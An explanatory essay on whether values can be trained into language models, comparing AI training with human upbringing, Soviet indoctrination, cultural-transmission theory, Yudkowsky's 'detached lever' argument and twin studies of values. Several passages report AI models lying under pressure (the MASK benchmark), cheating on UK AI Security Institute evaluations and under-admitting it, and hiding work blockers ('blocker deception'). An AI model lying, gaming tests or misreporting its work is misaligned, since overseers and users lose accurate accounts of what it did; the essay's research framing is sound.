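# What the Limits of Upbringing and Indoctrination Say About Training Values into AI

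## What it means to instill a value in a person or a model

To instill a value in someone is to bring them to hold a lasting goal or standard, such as honesty or loyalty to family, that guides their choices across many situations. Parents, schools, churches and governments have tried to do this, and psychologists, anthropologists and geneticists have studied how well they succeeded. The companies that build language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now face a version of the same task. These models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and their makers want them to act on values that people would call good.

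Writers on AI disagree about how far training on human text can instill values by itself. *Alignment By Default?*, a 2026 essay from the Cosmos Institute, argues that a model absorbs values along with language, since human writing is full of promises, accusations and excuses, and that later training only selects among those values. Sceptics answer that even human children do not simply adopt the values they are taught. *Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, cites the Soviet Union's failure to produce a selfless "New Soviet Man", and adds that imitating a drunk does not make a machine drunk. A president of the Association for Psychological Science has made a milder comparison with children, saying that parents have always had to raise independent beings who share their values and can also reject them.

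### Three readings of the claim

The claim that a model will pick up human values from human writing can mean at least three things, and good evidence for one may not support another.

On the weakest reading, the model can describe human values and recognize what follows from them. Hardly anyone now disputes that models can do this. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) built 15,000 multiple-choice questions from requests for advice on Reddit and asked four models which of four actions best expressed a given value. The models chose correctly 88.7% of the time on average, and human experts scored 91.3% on a sample of 50 questions. John Wentworth argued in *Alignment By Default* (2020), before chatbots were common, that any system good enough at predicting the world must contain human values somewhere, because it has to predict people, and that the hard part is getting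 the system to aim at them.

A stronger reading is that the model behaves as if it held the values: it gives considerate advice, keeps a civil tone, declines to help with a fraud. Here too the evidence is fairly good. When Huang and colleagues dropped the instruction to look for a particular value and simply asked what to do, the pattern of choices across ten models correlated at 0.99 with the averaged choices of 47 Americans. (Some of that agreement may come from the questions, since an option written to express "power" will often be poor advice for a family quarrel, whoever is choosing.)

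In the strongest sense, instilling values in a model means that they guide its behavior in situations unlike those in training, and continue to do so when an instruction, a reward or a chance to cheat favors acting against them. Most worries about AI safety are about this sense, because developers cannot test every situation in advance.

The weakest and strongest readings can be far apart, as they are for honesty. Almost any chatbot can write a sound essay on why lying is wrong. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested whether models tell the truth when it is inconvenient. They wrote 1,500 cases, each based on a factual proposition, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. They asked neutral questions three times to establish what the model took to be true, then used a separate prompt to give it a reason to say otherwise, such as having to write a press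 statement for a client. They counted a statement as a lie only if it contradicted the model's own neutral answer, so ignorance did not count against the model.

*The MASK Benchmark* found that ten leading models of the time lied in between 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63% (Grok 2) of cases. When asked later, models reported that they had lied. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). A shorter summary of the paper reports that explicitly instructing models to always be honest improved honesty by only about 12%.

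The problem persists in models several generations newer. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it had found cheating in all of its capability tests. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, when the institute asked models about their shortcuts in the cybersecurity tests, they admitted wrongdoing less than half the time. In November 2026 OpenAI said in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that, in two tests, its two new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than their predecessor did. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for the same models, covers this in a section on "blocker deception".

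A model that lies in this test may still value honesty. Ren and colleagues wrote prompts in which honesty conflicts with doing a job for somebody, and a model that lies for its client may be acting on something like loyalty or obedience, which people also value. The test measures where honesty ranks when it competes with something else. Psychologists treat people's values in much the same way.

### What psychologists mean by a value

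Most researchers use a scheme that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz published in 1992. It defines a value as a desirable goal that applies across situations and serves as a standard for judging actions, people and events. This definition distinguishes values from beliefs about facts, since someone who learns that a vaccine is safe may change their conduct completely without changing their values. It also distinguishes values from attitudes, which each concern one particular object, and from norms, which are rules for how to behave in one kind of setting.

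Schwartz distinguished ten basic values and placed them in four broad groups.

| Group | Value | What it aims at |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Independent thought and action |
| | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge |
| | Hedonism (shared with self-enhancement) | Pleasure for oneself |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by society's standards of competence |
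| | Power | Status, and control over people and resources |
| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self |
| | Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break expectations |
| | Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself |
| | Universalism | The welfare of all people, and of nature |

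Honesty has no row of its own; Schwartz counted it under benevolence.

The groups form two axes, with openness to change opposite conservation and self-enhancement opposite self-transcendence. The ten values are arranged in a circle around these axes. Neighboring values tend to go together and opposite values tend to conflict, so a person who gives great weight to tradition usually gives less to stimulation. Studies in 82 countries broadly support this structure. They also found that individuals differ a good deal in their priorities, but that the average order of priorities is similar in most societies.

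Nearly everyone cares about all ten values to some degree, but people rank them differently. The Portrait Values Questionnaire, one of the standard measures, describes a series of people in a sentence or two each and asks respondents how much each one is like them. Researchers then subtract a respondent's average rating from the score for each value to find that person's priorities. A school or a state that wants to make people selfless therefore has to do more than persuade them that kindness is good, which they probably believed already. It has to raise benevolence and universalism relative to achievement and power, and the change has to show when these values conflict.

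### Compliance and internalization

Compliance means acting in line with a value one doesn't hold, and only while rewards, threats or observers are present. Internalization means holding the value, so that it still guides conduct when they are gone. The distinction owes much to the social psychologist Herbert Kelman, who reviewed fifty years of work with it in *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (2006).

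Kelman's doctoral research already showed that people can conform more without changing their minds more. Seventh-grade pupils heard a talk about comic books that contradicted their opinions, then wrote essays giving their views. One group was strongly encouraged to support the speaker and guaranteed a reward for doing so, while another had much more freedom. The first group conformed more in their essays, but questionnaires given before and after showed that the freer group changed their minds more.

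In a later experiment, published in 1958, Kelman varied the source of the speaker's influence. Black college freshmen heard one of four taped interviews about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. The speaker came across as having power over rewards, as attractive, as a credible expert, or, for comparison, as none of these. Each student then filled in three questionnaires. The speaker would see the first but not the second, which still kept the speaker in mind. The third was neither seen by the speaker nor designed to bring the speaker to mind. Students who had heard the powerful speaker expressed the new opinion only on the first questionnaire, while those who had heard the credible speaker expressed it on all three.

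The attractive speaker's influence lasted only while students had the speaker in mind. Kelman called this identification, a third process in which people take on views as part of a relationship or a role. Kelman needed the category for cases such as religious conversion and "thought reform", where people change their beliefs yet depend on outside support to keep them. The experiment measured one opinion after one short tape, which is very different from a value held for years. Its method of measuring the same people with the influence present and with it removed still applies to larger cases.

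Kochanska, Coy and Murray (2001), in *The Development of Self-Regulation in the First Four Years of Life*, followed 108 children in Iowa, observing them at 14, 22, 33 and 45 months. Each mother told her child not to touch a shelf of attractive toys, and at other times to tidy up a large spill of toys. Observers noted whether the child took up the task eagerly (committed compliance) or cooperated only as long as the mother kept prompting (situational compliance). The mother then left the child with the forbidden toys for eight minutes or, at the two older ages, with the unfinished tidying for five minutes.

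Only committed compliance, the eager kind of obedience, was correlated with keeping the rule when alone. The link held at the time and at later ages, even after the researchers controlled for how forcefully the mother used her power. An observer who recorded only whether the child obeyed would have missed it, because both kinds of child obeyed. But the link was specific to the task. Children who eagerly left the toys alone were more likely to leave them alone later, but their eagerness was a poor predictor of tidying. By the definition above, these children had internalized a rule, but it is less clear that they had internalized a value. The study also doesn't show how much of the difference was due to the mothers, since fearful and self-controlled children also showed more committed compliance.

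### Three ways of measuring

Most research on values relies on questionnaires, which record what people endorse, or would like others to think they endorse. These answers match choices only loosely. Huang and colleagues compared each group's questionnaire profile across the ten values with its pattern of choices in the Reddit dilemmas, and found a correlation of 0.41 for people and 0.32 for models. These figures are rough because each rests on only ten values, the human participants gave the same answer to a repeated question just 69% of the time, and choosing an option for a stranger's dilemma is still a questionnaire response. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap between the values models stated and the dialogue they then wrote, across 4,941 scenarios. Having the models reason explicitly did not close the gap, and checking and rewriting the finished dialogue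 worked better than intervening in the reasoning.

Behavior under observation is better evidence of what people do than a questionnaire, but it doesn't show whether they have internalized a value or are only complying with it. A well-behaved pupil at a strict boarding school may be doing either.

Behavior after release is the most telling of the three, but it is hard to interpret. The released person faces new pressures, and an old habit can outlast the conviction behind it. A single lapse proves little because, as Kelman noted, an internalized value can still lose to a competing one. People usually have an identifiable moment of release, such as when a child leaves home, a prisoner goes free or a government falls. For a language model, researchers have to construct that moment with unfamiliar tasks, conflicting incentives or situations that carry no sign of a test, and they cannot be certain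 that the model interprets the situation as real.

### How a language model gets its behavior

Developers train a language model in stages, and the dispute is mainly about the first, called pretraining. In this stage, the model is given the opening of a document, such as a news story, a piece of code or a forum argument, and learns to predict what comes next, repeating this over a vast collection of text. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* compares the result to an extremely sophisticated autocomplete. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model.

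Predicting text about people requires some model of people. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a story the model completed, Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants too, and he writes a lukewarm reference. To continue the story plausibly, the model needs some grasp of ambition, friendship and guilt. It could have written a generous David just as easily, and a reader could not tell from either version whether the model itself is selfish or kind. Pretraining is a form of imitation learning, in which the learner reproduces what others do or write and does not learn from the consequences of its own acts.

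Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers adjust the model so that helpful and accurate replies become more likely and harmful ones less likely. They do this partly with example conversations between a user and an assistant, and partly with rewards, where the model writes its own answers and a grader scores them. Rewards raise the problem of compliance, because a model can learn what earns a high score without learning what the score was meant to measure.

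This complicates the evidence on honesty and on advice. Ren and colleagues and Huang and colleagues tested only models that had been through post-training, so it is unclear whether the models' good conduct and lies come from human writing or from post-training. Separating the two influences requires comparing base models with the assistants that developers make from them.

Two questions remain, and they call for different evidence. First, which values have people managed to instill in others, so that the values still guided conduct after the teachers or guards had gone, and which have they failed to instill? Second, does the answer carry over to models? A child has an innate reward system, brain machinery that makes some experiences pleasant and others painful and so steers what the child learns to want. A language model starts without one and begins by imitating. That might make it easier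 to shape than a child, but it might also mean that the model lacks whatever upbringing acts on when it works.

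## Theories of how people take up a culture

A school that wants to raise selfless children can control much of what they hear, but not how they interpret it. Researchers who study cultural transmission, or how people learn values, beliefs and skills from each other, disagree about what children do with a lesson. Some think children mostly copy the people around them. The anthropologist Dan Sperber thinks they reconstruct each lesson, tending towards versions that come easily to the human mind. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides think inborn mental mechanisms respond to particular cues, so a lesson without the right cue may have little effect.

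All of these theories hold that human nature is partly inborn and that people learn from one another. They differ in which lessons they predict people will fail to learn. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky built on the work of Tooby and Cosmides to argue that raising an AI kindly would not make it kind.

### Copying parents, majorities and successful people

The Stanford geneticists Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman published the first mathematical models of cultural transmission in 1973. They were responding to public claims that genes determine intelligence, according to *Half a century of quantitative cultural evolution* (Fogarty, Kandler and colleagues, 2024). They took the equations that biologists use for genes and changed the rules of inheritance, because a child gets genes only from two parents but can learn a value from a parent, an unrelated adult or another child. A family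 can keep unusual values for generations if children learn only from their parents, but differences between families soon disappear if children learn from adults at random.

One of the 1973 models combined genes with teaching to predict how alike relatives should be. Resemblance alone does not show that parents passed on their values by example or teaching. Devout parents may have devout children because the children copied them, copied neighbors of the same faith, or inherited a similar temperament. Fieldwork in 1986 among the Aka, a foraging people of Central Africa, found that parents were extremely important as teachers, but that study concerned practical skills.

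Starting in 1978, the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson added psychology to these models. In their version, people are choosy about whom they copy. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* (Acerbi and Mesoudi, 2015) describes the main rules. Conformist learners adopt whatever most people do, while others prefer to copy people of high status. Learners may also compare several practices and pick the one that seems to work best or appeals to them most.

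Conformity alone can decide whether a new value spreads. Suppose that 30% of adults hold it, and that each child looks at nine adults and adopts whichever value most of them hold. Only about 10% of the children will adopt the new value, and fewer than one in a thousand of the grandchildren. If 70% of adults hold it at the start, about 90% of the children and more than 99.9% of the grandchildren will adopt it. So a value that a government has taught to a large minority may nearly disappear within two generations, but once a clear majority holds it, imitation can spread it to almost everyone else.

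Boyd and Richerson, in *Culture, Adaptation, and Innateness*, use the kayak to explain why evolution would produce such trusting learners. Arctic hunters built kayaks that sometimes weighed less than 15 kg and could keep up 7 knots in freezing seas. A stranger on an Arctic beach with driftwood and sealskins would almost certainly fail to build one, and nobody could find the best frame, joints and skins alone by trial and error. Builders improved the design in small steps over many generations, and each young hunter did best to adopt the existing design with only slight changes.

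The same trust that lets people learn to build a kayak without being able to judge its design can also lead them to adopt superstitions. Boyd and Richerson argue that natural selection could not remove this weakness without also removing the benefit of learning from others. They include ethical norms and social attitudes among the things that people acquire with little if any modification.

If this is right, teachers can instill a great deal, including values that don't benefit the people who hold them. They should fail mainly when parents, classmates and admired adults visibly live by other values. A value can also die out after individuals have adopted it. Boyd and Richerson mention the Shakers, a Christian sect that failed to recruit followers and, being celibate, had no children to teach.

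But the kayak example may make the theory look stronger than it is, because people who copy a good boat benefit from it themselves. People who adopt a norm of selflessness benefit others at a loss to themselves, so learners might reasonably trust their elders less about sacrifice than about boats.

### Rebuilding what others teach

Sperber (1996), in *Author's presentation of Explaining Culture*, doubts that people strictly copy ideas. He describes transmission as a process of transformation, with exact copying as the limiting case of zero change. A learner hears words or watches behavior, guesses at the idea behind them and constructs a version of it.

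A talk published by Edge illustrates this with Little Red Riding Hood. Someone tells the story but forgets to say that the grandmother gets out of the wolf's belly. The next teller will probably put the rescue back, perhaps without noticing that anything was missing, because the story works better with it. Sperber uses the term "attractor" for a version that such changes converge on. For a value, an attractor is the level people drift towards when nobody is trying to influence them.

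Suppose a survey scores concern for strangers from 0 to 100, and the average settles at 50 if left alone. A state's schools raise one generation's average to 70 and then close. Each new generation learns from the one before, but its average moves 30% of the way back to 50. If the original shift is *d* and each later generation loses a fraction *r* of what remains, the shift after *n* generations is *d*(1 − *r*)ⁿ.

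| Generations since the schools closed | Average score | Share of the original shift left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0 | 100% |
| 1 | 64.0 | 70% |
| 2 | 59.8 | 49% |
| 3 | 56.9 | 34% |
| 4 | 54.8 | 24% |
| 5 | 53.4 | 17% |

The 30% figure is only an illustration. The rule that each learner moves a fixed fraction of the way to an attractor comes from Henrich and Boyd's *On Modeling Cognition and Culture* (2002), which used 50% in its simulation. Experimenters can look for such a pull by passing material down a chain of people in a laboratory.

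With these numbers, the effect of indoctrination fades slowly, and mostly after the indoctrination has ended. The first generation to grow up without the schools still keeps 70% of the shift. If the schools had stayed open and added six points per generation, they would have exactly offset the loss. The average would have stayed at 70 for as long as the teaching continued, and the population would have looked permanently changed to an outside observer.

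The calculation also assumes a single resting point. Henrich and Boyd, replying to Sperber and like-minded anthropologists, pointed out that there may be several. In Illinois, for instance, nearly all sharecropping contracts either split the crop equally or give the landowner two-thirds, depending on the community. Suppose scores on the survey of concern for strangers had a second resting point at 100, with the boundary between the two at 80. Raising a generation's score above 80 could then have a lasting effect, while the effect of a smaller push would fade. If a generation were raised to 85, its children would score 89.5 instead of falling back, and later generations would move towards 100.

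Henrich and Boyd also showed that a tradition can survive learners' mistakes. They supposed that each learner misreads any one person's views 20% of the time, but observes ten people and adopts the view that seems most common. When nearly everyone holds the same view, only about 2% of learners end up with the wrong one. Two groups that start different can therefore stay different, even in the same surroundings.

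The idea of an attractor is easy to misuse. If researchers decide that a value was near an attractor only because it lasted, or far from one only because it faded, the theory can explain any outcome. To avoid this circularity, they have to say beforehand what pulls people toward some values. *What are cultural attractors?* also distinguishes four uses of the term, which makes it easy to misread.

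Claidière and Sperber (2024), in *Cultural Attractors*, explain why languages divide up colors differently but not at random. The divisions depend partly on human color vision and speakers' need for an efficient vocabulary, and partly on local conditions such as the amount of ultraviolet light and the presence of large bodies of water. They stress that people create some of the influences on culture themselves, as they did with literacy. A state might therefore do better to change these influences, for example by changing how people earn a living, than to keep working against them.

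Supporters of copying and rebuilding disagree less than they once did. Acerbi and Mesoudi see no real conflict between the two views. Parents naming a baby usually copy an existing name exactly, while someone telling the story of Cinderella reconstructs it. Boyd and Richerson's own models include a process called guided variation, in which everybody alters what they learned in the same direction and the population soon converges on what individuals prefer. Selflessness might be passed on more like a name or more like a story, and finding out which would require evidence about values specifically.

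### Evolved machinery and its cues

Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, imagine that aliens have replaced every human with an identical jukebox. Each jukebox holds thousands of songs and selects one according to its location, the date and the time, so all the jukeboxes in Rio play one song while all those in Beijing play another. A jukebox moved from Rio to Beijing appears to take up the local fashion. An observer would see something very like human cultures, although no jukebox had learned anything from another.

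Tooby and Cosmides use "evoked culture" for differences between groups that arise because different environments bring out different responses from the same human mind, and "transmitted culture" for what people learn from each other. They suggest that hunter-gatherer groups may differ in their attitudes to sharing because of evoked culture. They admit that their jukebox analogy is an extreme case and expect the two kinds of culture to work together. For example, a drought or a war may put a whole group into a new frame of mind, which makes certain ideas attractive, and those ideas then spread by learning.

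A child learning transmitted culture sees only what other people do and has to infer the ideas behind it. Tooby and Cosmides also think this would be impossible without many inborn expectations about people and the world. Up to this point, they agree with Sperber.

They also argue that natural selection would have worked strongly against minds that were completely open to manipulation. Other people's interests conflict with a child's, and in many matters so do those of parents and siblings. A child who accepted everything others taught it about its own interests would therefore lose out.

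This suggests that children will resist lessons that serve the teacher at their expense, and that a change in living conditions can alter values that years of lessons did not. It is much less clear which values will fail to take hold. People may be open to many values even if they aren't open to all of them, and if the mind has a fixed repertoire of values, we still don't know whether selflessness is part of it.

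Boyd and Richerson also object that the well-documented adaptations special to humans are few and solve problems that every human group faces, such as choosing a mate or learning a language. People learn to build kayaks without an inborn module for it. By the same reasoning, people might acquire a value without an inborn adaptation specific to it.

### The detached lever

Yudkowsky applied these ideas to AI in *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008), an essay on the website Read the Sequences. The title comes from a science-fiction show that Yudkowsky had only heard about. The heroes capture an alien ship that can dematerialize to fly through asteroids. Their captain pries off the lever that controls this and takes it back to their own ship, which can then dematerialize too. In reality, the lever would do nothing without the machinery it was connected to.

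Yudkowsky thought AI researchers were making the same mistake when they typed facts such as "apple is-a fruit" into a program and expected it to understand apples. The word "apple" affects a person as it does because it triggers a lot of machinery for recognizing, grasping and tasting apples. People overlook that machinery because it is hidden and always present, whereas the word comes and goes.

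On this view, a kind upbringing triggers an inborn response. Yudkowsky compares it to cold weather. An animal that grows a thick coat only when the temperature drops needs more genetic complexity than one that always has a thick coat, because it must also be able to sense cold and grow fur in response. In the same way, a child who becomes kind in response to kindness needs more inborn equipment than a child who would be kind regardless. Upbringing cannot instill a culture in an animal that lacks the inborn equipment for it, so a fish could not be raised in a human religion.

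The inborn response can also be something other than imitation. When children grow up among adults who speak a mixture of makeshift languages, they develop a true language, called a creole. They take its words from the adults but create much of its structure themselves, including syntax that was missing from what they heard.

Yudkowsky's other human example is the Soviet worker. He argues that Marxists, despite their posters and control of childhood education, could not raise perfect workers and bureaucrats because human genes do not produce selflessness in any known childhood environment. Even the inborn tendency to return kindness for kindness and hatred for hatred is conditional, since too much unconditional kindness can spoil a child and many abused children grow up to be decent parents. Yudkowsky cites no study of Soviet children, and surveys of people who grew up under communism are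 a better guide to how their schooling affected them.

Loving and occasionally strict parenting affects human children by activating mechanisms that evolved over millions of years. In an AI without those mechanisms, it would have nothing to activate. In Yudkowsky's example, a machine that only wants to maximize the number of paperclips would still want that after a happy childhood. Its designers would have to build in the response to kindness themselves, and Yudkowsky thought it would be easier to build in kindness directly.

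The essay describes programmers writing an AI's reactions line by line. Developers don't make language models that way, so the argument may or may not hold for these models.

### Alexander's rival explanation

Yudkowsky discussed the human side of the argument with the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander in a 2022 chatroom conversation, published in 2023. They began with a child who is punished for stealing. The child might learn not to steal (internalization) or only not to get caught (compliance). Alexander asked why most children end up with at least some real aversion to stealing, and why an AI would not.

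Yudkowsky returned to the fur coat example and also described evolution as supplying children with a list of ready-made parts. With the right experiences, children assemble these parts into something close to ordinary morality. In his account, the Soviets got "Old Humans" because their training did not activate any parts for a new kind of person.

Alexander accepted that this might be true but suggested that ordinary learning could also produce lasting values, without any special mechanism for morality. In this account, when a five-year-old tries to steal a cookie, the child's brain tests two rules, "never steal" and "don't steal if you'll get caught". Five-year-olds are bad at judging when they will get caught, so following the second rule keeps leading to punishment. The child settles on "never steal" and, as a more cunning adult, never checks whether the other rule would now work.

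Yudkowsky gave three answers. The first, which he called "facile", was that the Soviets had believed in such a model of human psychology, without innate instincts, and that their failure to build new people had falsified it.

The Soviet case, however, is a weak test of Alexander's account, which depends on early punishment being nearly certain. If Soviet children saw adults take things from work and get away with it, his account would also predict that they would not grow up selfless. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need a case in which children became selfish even though selfish behavior had reliably failed throughout their childhood.

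Yudkowsky's next answer was about detecting cheaters. In the Wason selection task, people decide which cards to turn over to check an if-then rule. They do badly when the rule is about letters and numbers, but much better when it is a social rule such as a minimum drinking age. Many evolutionary psychologists conclude that humans have an inborn mechanism for detecting cheaters. Critics reply that familiar, sensible rules are easier to reason about whether or not cheating is involved. Language models also reason better when the content makes sense, even though they did not evolve to detect cheaters, but they may have learned this pattern from human writing.

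The last answer was all of experimental psychology, which is too broad to check. It is also better evidence for inborn social instincts than for any particular limit on what a child can come to value.

In the conversation, Yudkowsky also suggested where human kindness might have come from. On this account, an animal that predicts others by imagining itself in their place already has most of what it needs for sympathy. A small evolutionary change could then make it feel some of what it imagines, so that it winces when somebody else drops a rock on their foot. By Yudkowsky's rough estimate, all the inherited instructions for wiring the brain fit into about 7.5 megabytes. This assumes that 90% of the human genome's 750 megabytes, itself an approximate figure, is junk and that a tenth of the rest concerns the brain.

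Alexander wondered why engineers could not find out how evolution had done this and give an AI the same design. Yudkowsky replied that nothing like current training methods would produce a mind resembling an evolved human with a childhood. He added that even if a few things went as well in an AI as they do in ordinary children, that would not be enough to make it safe.

### Which premises are empirical

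The point about the fur coat is almost a logical truth, since anything that responds to a condition must have some way of detecting it. The other premises are claims about what people and machines are like, and each could be false.

| Premise | Evidence that could test it |
|---|---|
| Children need inborn machinery to take up a culture | Hardly anyone disputes this |
| The machinery sharply limits which values upbringing can instill | Twin and adoption studies, copying experiments, communities that taught unusual values |
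| Soviet indoctrination left people's values much as they were | Surveys that compare people who went through it with similar people who did not |
| It failed because of human nature | Cases in which the teaching was more thorough, or daily life rewarded what the teachers taught |
| An AI has nothing that does the work of the human machinery | Experiments on AI systems |

A state can fail to produce selfless workers and still measurably shift people's values, so the two premises about the Soviet Union are distinct, though easy to confuse. Yudkowsky's essay and the later conversation both treat the Soviet outcome as a plain failure, which leaves no room for partial success.

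Changes in values after a regime falls can also help distinguish the three theories. If people mainly copy one another, a value that most people held should persist without official support. If they rebuild what they learn, the value should fade a little with each generation. If living conditions evoke values, people's values should change when their circumstances do, including those of adults who finished school long before.

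None of this would by itself settle whether values can be trained into AI. If the Soviets had succeeded completely, Yudkowsky could still say that human machinery is more flexible than it seemed and that an AI lacks that machinery. Their failure is just as inconclusive, because a system without human instincts would also lack whatever in those instincts resisted indoctrination.

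## Twin and adoption studies of values

Parents have more time with a child than any school or government does, and most want to pass on at least some of their values. Their children often resemble them. In PsyPost's *Most parents do not successfully transmit their political values to their children*, the political scientist Pete Hatemi complains that researchers have simply treated this resemblance as evidence that parents transmit their politics. Because parents also pass on genes, other researchers study twins and adopted children to separate the effects of genes from those of upbringing.

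### How the twin method works

Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds of twins usually grow up together, so if identical twins are more alike in some value than fraternal twins, researchers attribute the extra similarity to genes.

They divide the differences between people into three parts:

- Heritability (A) is the share of the differences in one population that is associated with genetic differences.
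- Shared environment (C) is everything non-genetic that makes children from the same home more alike, such as their parents' teaching or the neighborhood.
- Non-shared environment (E) is everything non-genetic that makes them differ, including separate friends, chance and errors of measurement.

Two correlations are enough to estimate all three. Identical twins, whom geneticists call monozygotic (MZ), resemble each other through all of A and all of C, so their correlation is rMZ = A + C. Fraternal or dizygotic (DZ) twins share only half of the genetic part, so rDZ = A/2 + C. Solving the two equations gives:

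- A = 2(rMZ − rDZ)
- C = 2rDZ − rMZ
- E = 1 − rMZ

Suppose that identical twins' scores for tradition correlate at 0.60 and fraternal twins' scores at 0.45. Then A is 2 × (0.60 − 0.45), or 30%. C is 2 × 0.45 − 0.60, also 30%, and E is the remaining 40%.

Most researchers now fit statistical models that rest on the same reasoning. If a model fits the twins' scores equally well without C, they usually drop C and report it as zero. Schermer, Vernon and colleagues (2011) warn in *A behavior genetic study of the connection between social values and personality* that such a zero does not mean the shared environment has no effect.

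### Assumptions that can fail

The formulas assume that identical twins' surroundings are no more alike than fraternal twins' in ways that affect the value. If parents treat identical twins more alike, or the twins copy each other more, the method counts the extra likeness as genetic, which overstates A and understates C.

The method also assumes that the effects of genes add up, but some effects depend on particular combinations of gene variants. Identical twins share every combination, while fraternal twins share at most a quarter of them, so these effects do little to make fraternal twins alike. As a result, the method again overestimates the influence of genes and underestimates that of the shared environment.

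Assortative mating, the tendency to choose partners like oneself, has the opposite effect. Two traditional parents may carry similar gene variants, and their fraternal twins would then share more than half of the relevant variants, while identical twins share all of them in any case. This narrows the gap between the identical-twin and fraternal-twin correlations, so the method underestimates A and overestimates C.

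The correlations of 0.60 and 0.45 in the example could therefore come from quite different mixtures of causes.

| What is really happening | Genes | Shared environment |
|---|---|---|
| All the assumptions hold | 30% | 30% |
| More similar surroundings add 0.05 to identical twins' correlation | 20% | 35% |
| Gene combinations that only identical twins share account for 5% of the differences | 25% | 35% |
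| The parents' own scores correlate at 0.25 | 40% | 20% |

The last row uses an equation from Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath's *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations* (2016). The row's figure for parents is realistic, since in the German families they studied, the correlation between mothers' and fathers' values ranged from 0.03 for benevolence to 0.28 for stimulation.

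Including other relatives in a twin study can expose such errors. *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear*, a post on the blog The Infinitesimal, describes an analysis that included adoptees, foster parents and spouses. Estimated heritability was 56% using twins alone but 33% using the full set of relatives, with another 27% attributed to cultural transmission. Part of the gap arose because identical twins had more similar environments than fraternal twins. The trait seems to have been IQ, so the numbers don't apply to values, but an error of that size would change most conclusions people draw from twin studies.

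### Estimates for values

*Fifty Years of Twin Studies* (2015), by Polderman, Benyamin and colleagues, is the largest summary of twin research. It covers virtually every twin study of complex human traits published between 1958 and 2012, a total of 2,748 publications and 17,804 traits. Averaged across all traits, the published estimates were that genes explain 49% of the variation between people and shared environment explains 17%.

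For social values, identical twins correlated at 0.49 and fraternal twins at 0.41, a much smaller gap than for most traits. By the formulas, genes account for 16% of the variation and shared environment for 33%. When Polderman and colleagues averaged the individual studies' published estimates instead, the figure for shared environment was 27%, still well above the average for all traits. They also named religion and spirituality, education, and conduct disorders as traits that the shared environment seems to influence substantially.

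The 16% genetic figure is very rough. Only 45 of the social values in the collection had a correlation for fraternal twins, and the uncertainty in the two correlations means the figure could be anywhere from zero to about 43%. The category is also broad and probably includes religious and political attitudes as well as values in Schwartz's sense.

Upbringing has a smaller effect in studies of Schwartz's values. *Beyond culture and the family* (Twito and Knafo-Noam, 2020) reviewed all published twin studies of values. In most studies, identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins on most values. Statistically significant heritability estimates ranged from 24.5% to 85.7%, and the effects of the shared environment were generally weaker. The non-shared environment had some influence on every value.

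A range that wide is hard to use, and two studies of the same values show little agreement in their details. In 2008, Schermer and colleagues published results from 690 Australian twins aged 18 to 33, who had filled in the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Kandler and colleagues gave a shortened version to 399 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11.

| Value | Genes, Australian adults | Genes, German children | Shared environment, Australian adults | Shared environment, German children |
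|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 28% | 40% | 0% | 1% |
| Conformity | 38% | 27% | 0% | 11% |
| Security | 31% | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| Power | 11% | 21% | 14% | 16% |
| Achievement | 0% | 47% | 14% | 0% |
| Hedonism | 18% | 12% | 5% | 13% |
| Stimulation | 19% | 23% | 0% | 9% |
| Self-direction | 15% | 39% | 14% | 1% |

Achievement looks entirely environmental in Australia and about half genetic in Germany, while the pattern for security is nearly the reverse. The difference in age may explain some of this, but the small samples alone would be enough to produce it. For tradition, which only the Australians rated, the estimated genetic share was 38%, with a margin of error from 1% to 62%. These estimates are too imprecise to show that one value is easier to teach than another.

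The two countries' averages across the eight values agree much better. Genes account for about 20% of the differences in Australia and 26% in Germany, and the shared environment for about 6% and 8%. The non-shared environment accounts for most of the differences in both countries.

Schermer and colleagues' 2011 paper reports higher heritabilities, from 36% for enjoyment to 63% for prosocial values, and no significant effect of shared environment. The Canadian twins in the study ranked two lists of 18 values by importance. The scales built from these rankings were not very consistent, and the genetic estimates rest on only 93 identical and 50 same-sex fraternal pairs. On the prosocial scale, identical twins correlated at 0.68 and fraternal twins at 0.06. The simple formula for heritability, which doubles the difference between these correlations, would give 124%, which is impossible. Either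 an assumption behind the formula fails badly for this value, perhaps because gene combinations matter or identical twins influence each other, or the small sample produced a chance result.

### What parents add

Shared environment includes parents' influence, but also the school, friends and town that siblings have in common. Kandler and colleagues could study parents' influence more specifically because they also questioned 388 of the twins' mothers and 249 of their fathers.

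A child inherits half of each parent's genes, so if genes alone made parents and children alike, the correlation between their values should be about half the heritability, or slightly more when the parents resemble each other. A higher correlation would suggest that children also learn values from their parents. For the contrast between self-transcendence and self-enhancement, heritability was 47%, so the correlation expected from genes alone is at least 0.23. The correlations between parents and children ranged from 0.11 to 0.22, so there was no additional likeness to attribute to teaching or example.

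On average across the eight values, learning from parents accounted for about 1% of the differences between children. Other environmental influences that twins shared, perhaps including friends, accounted for 7%.

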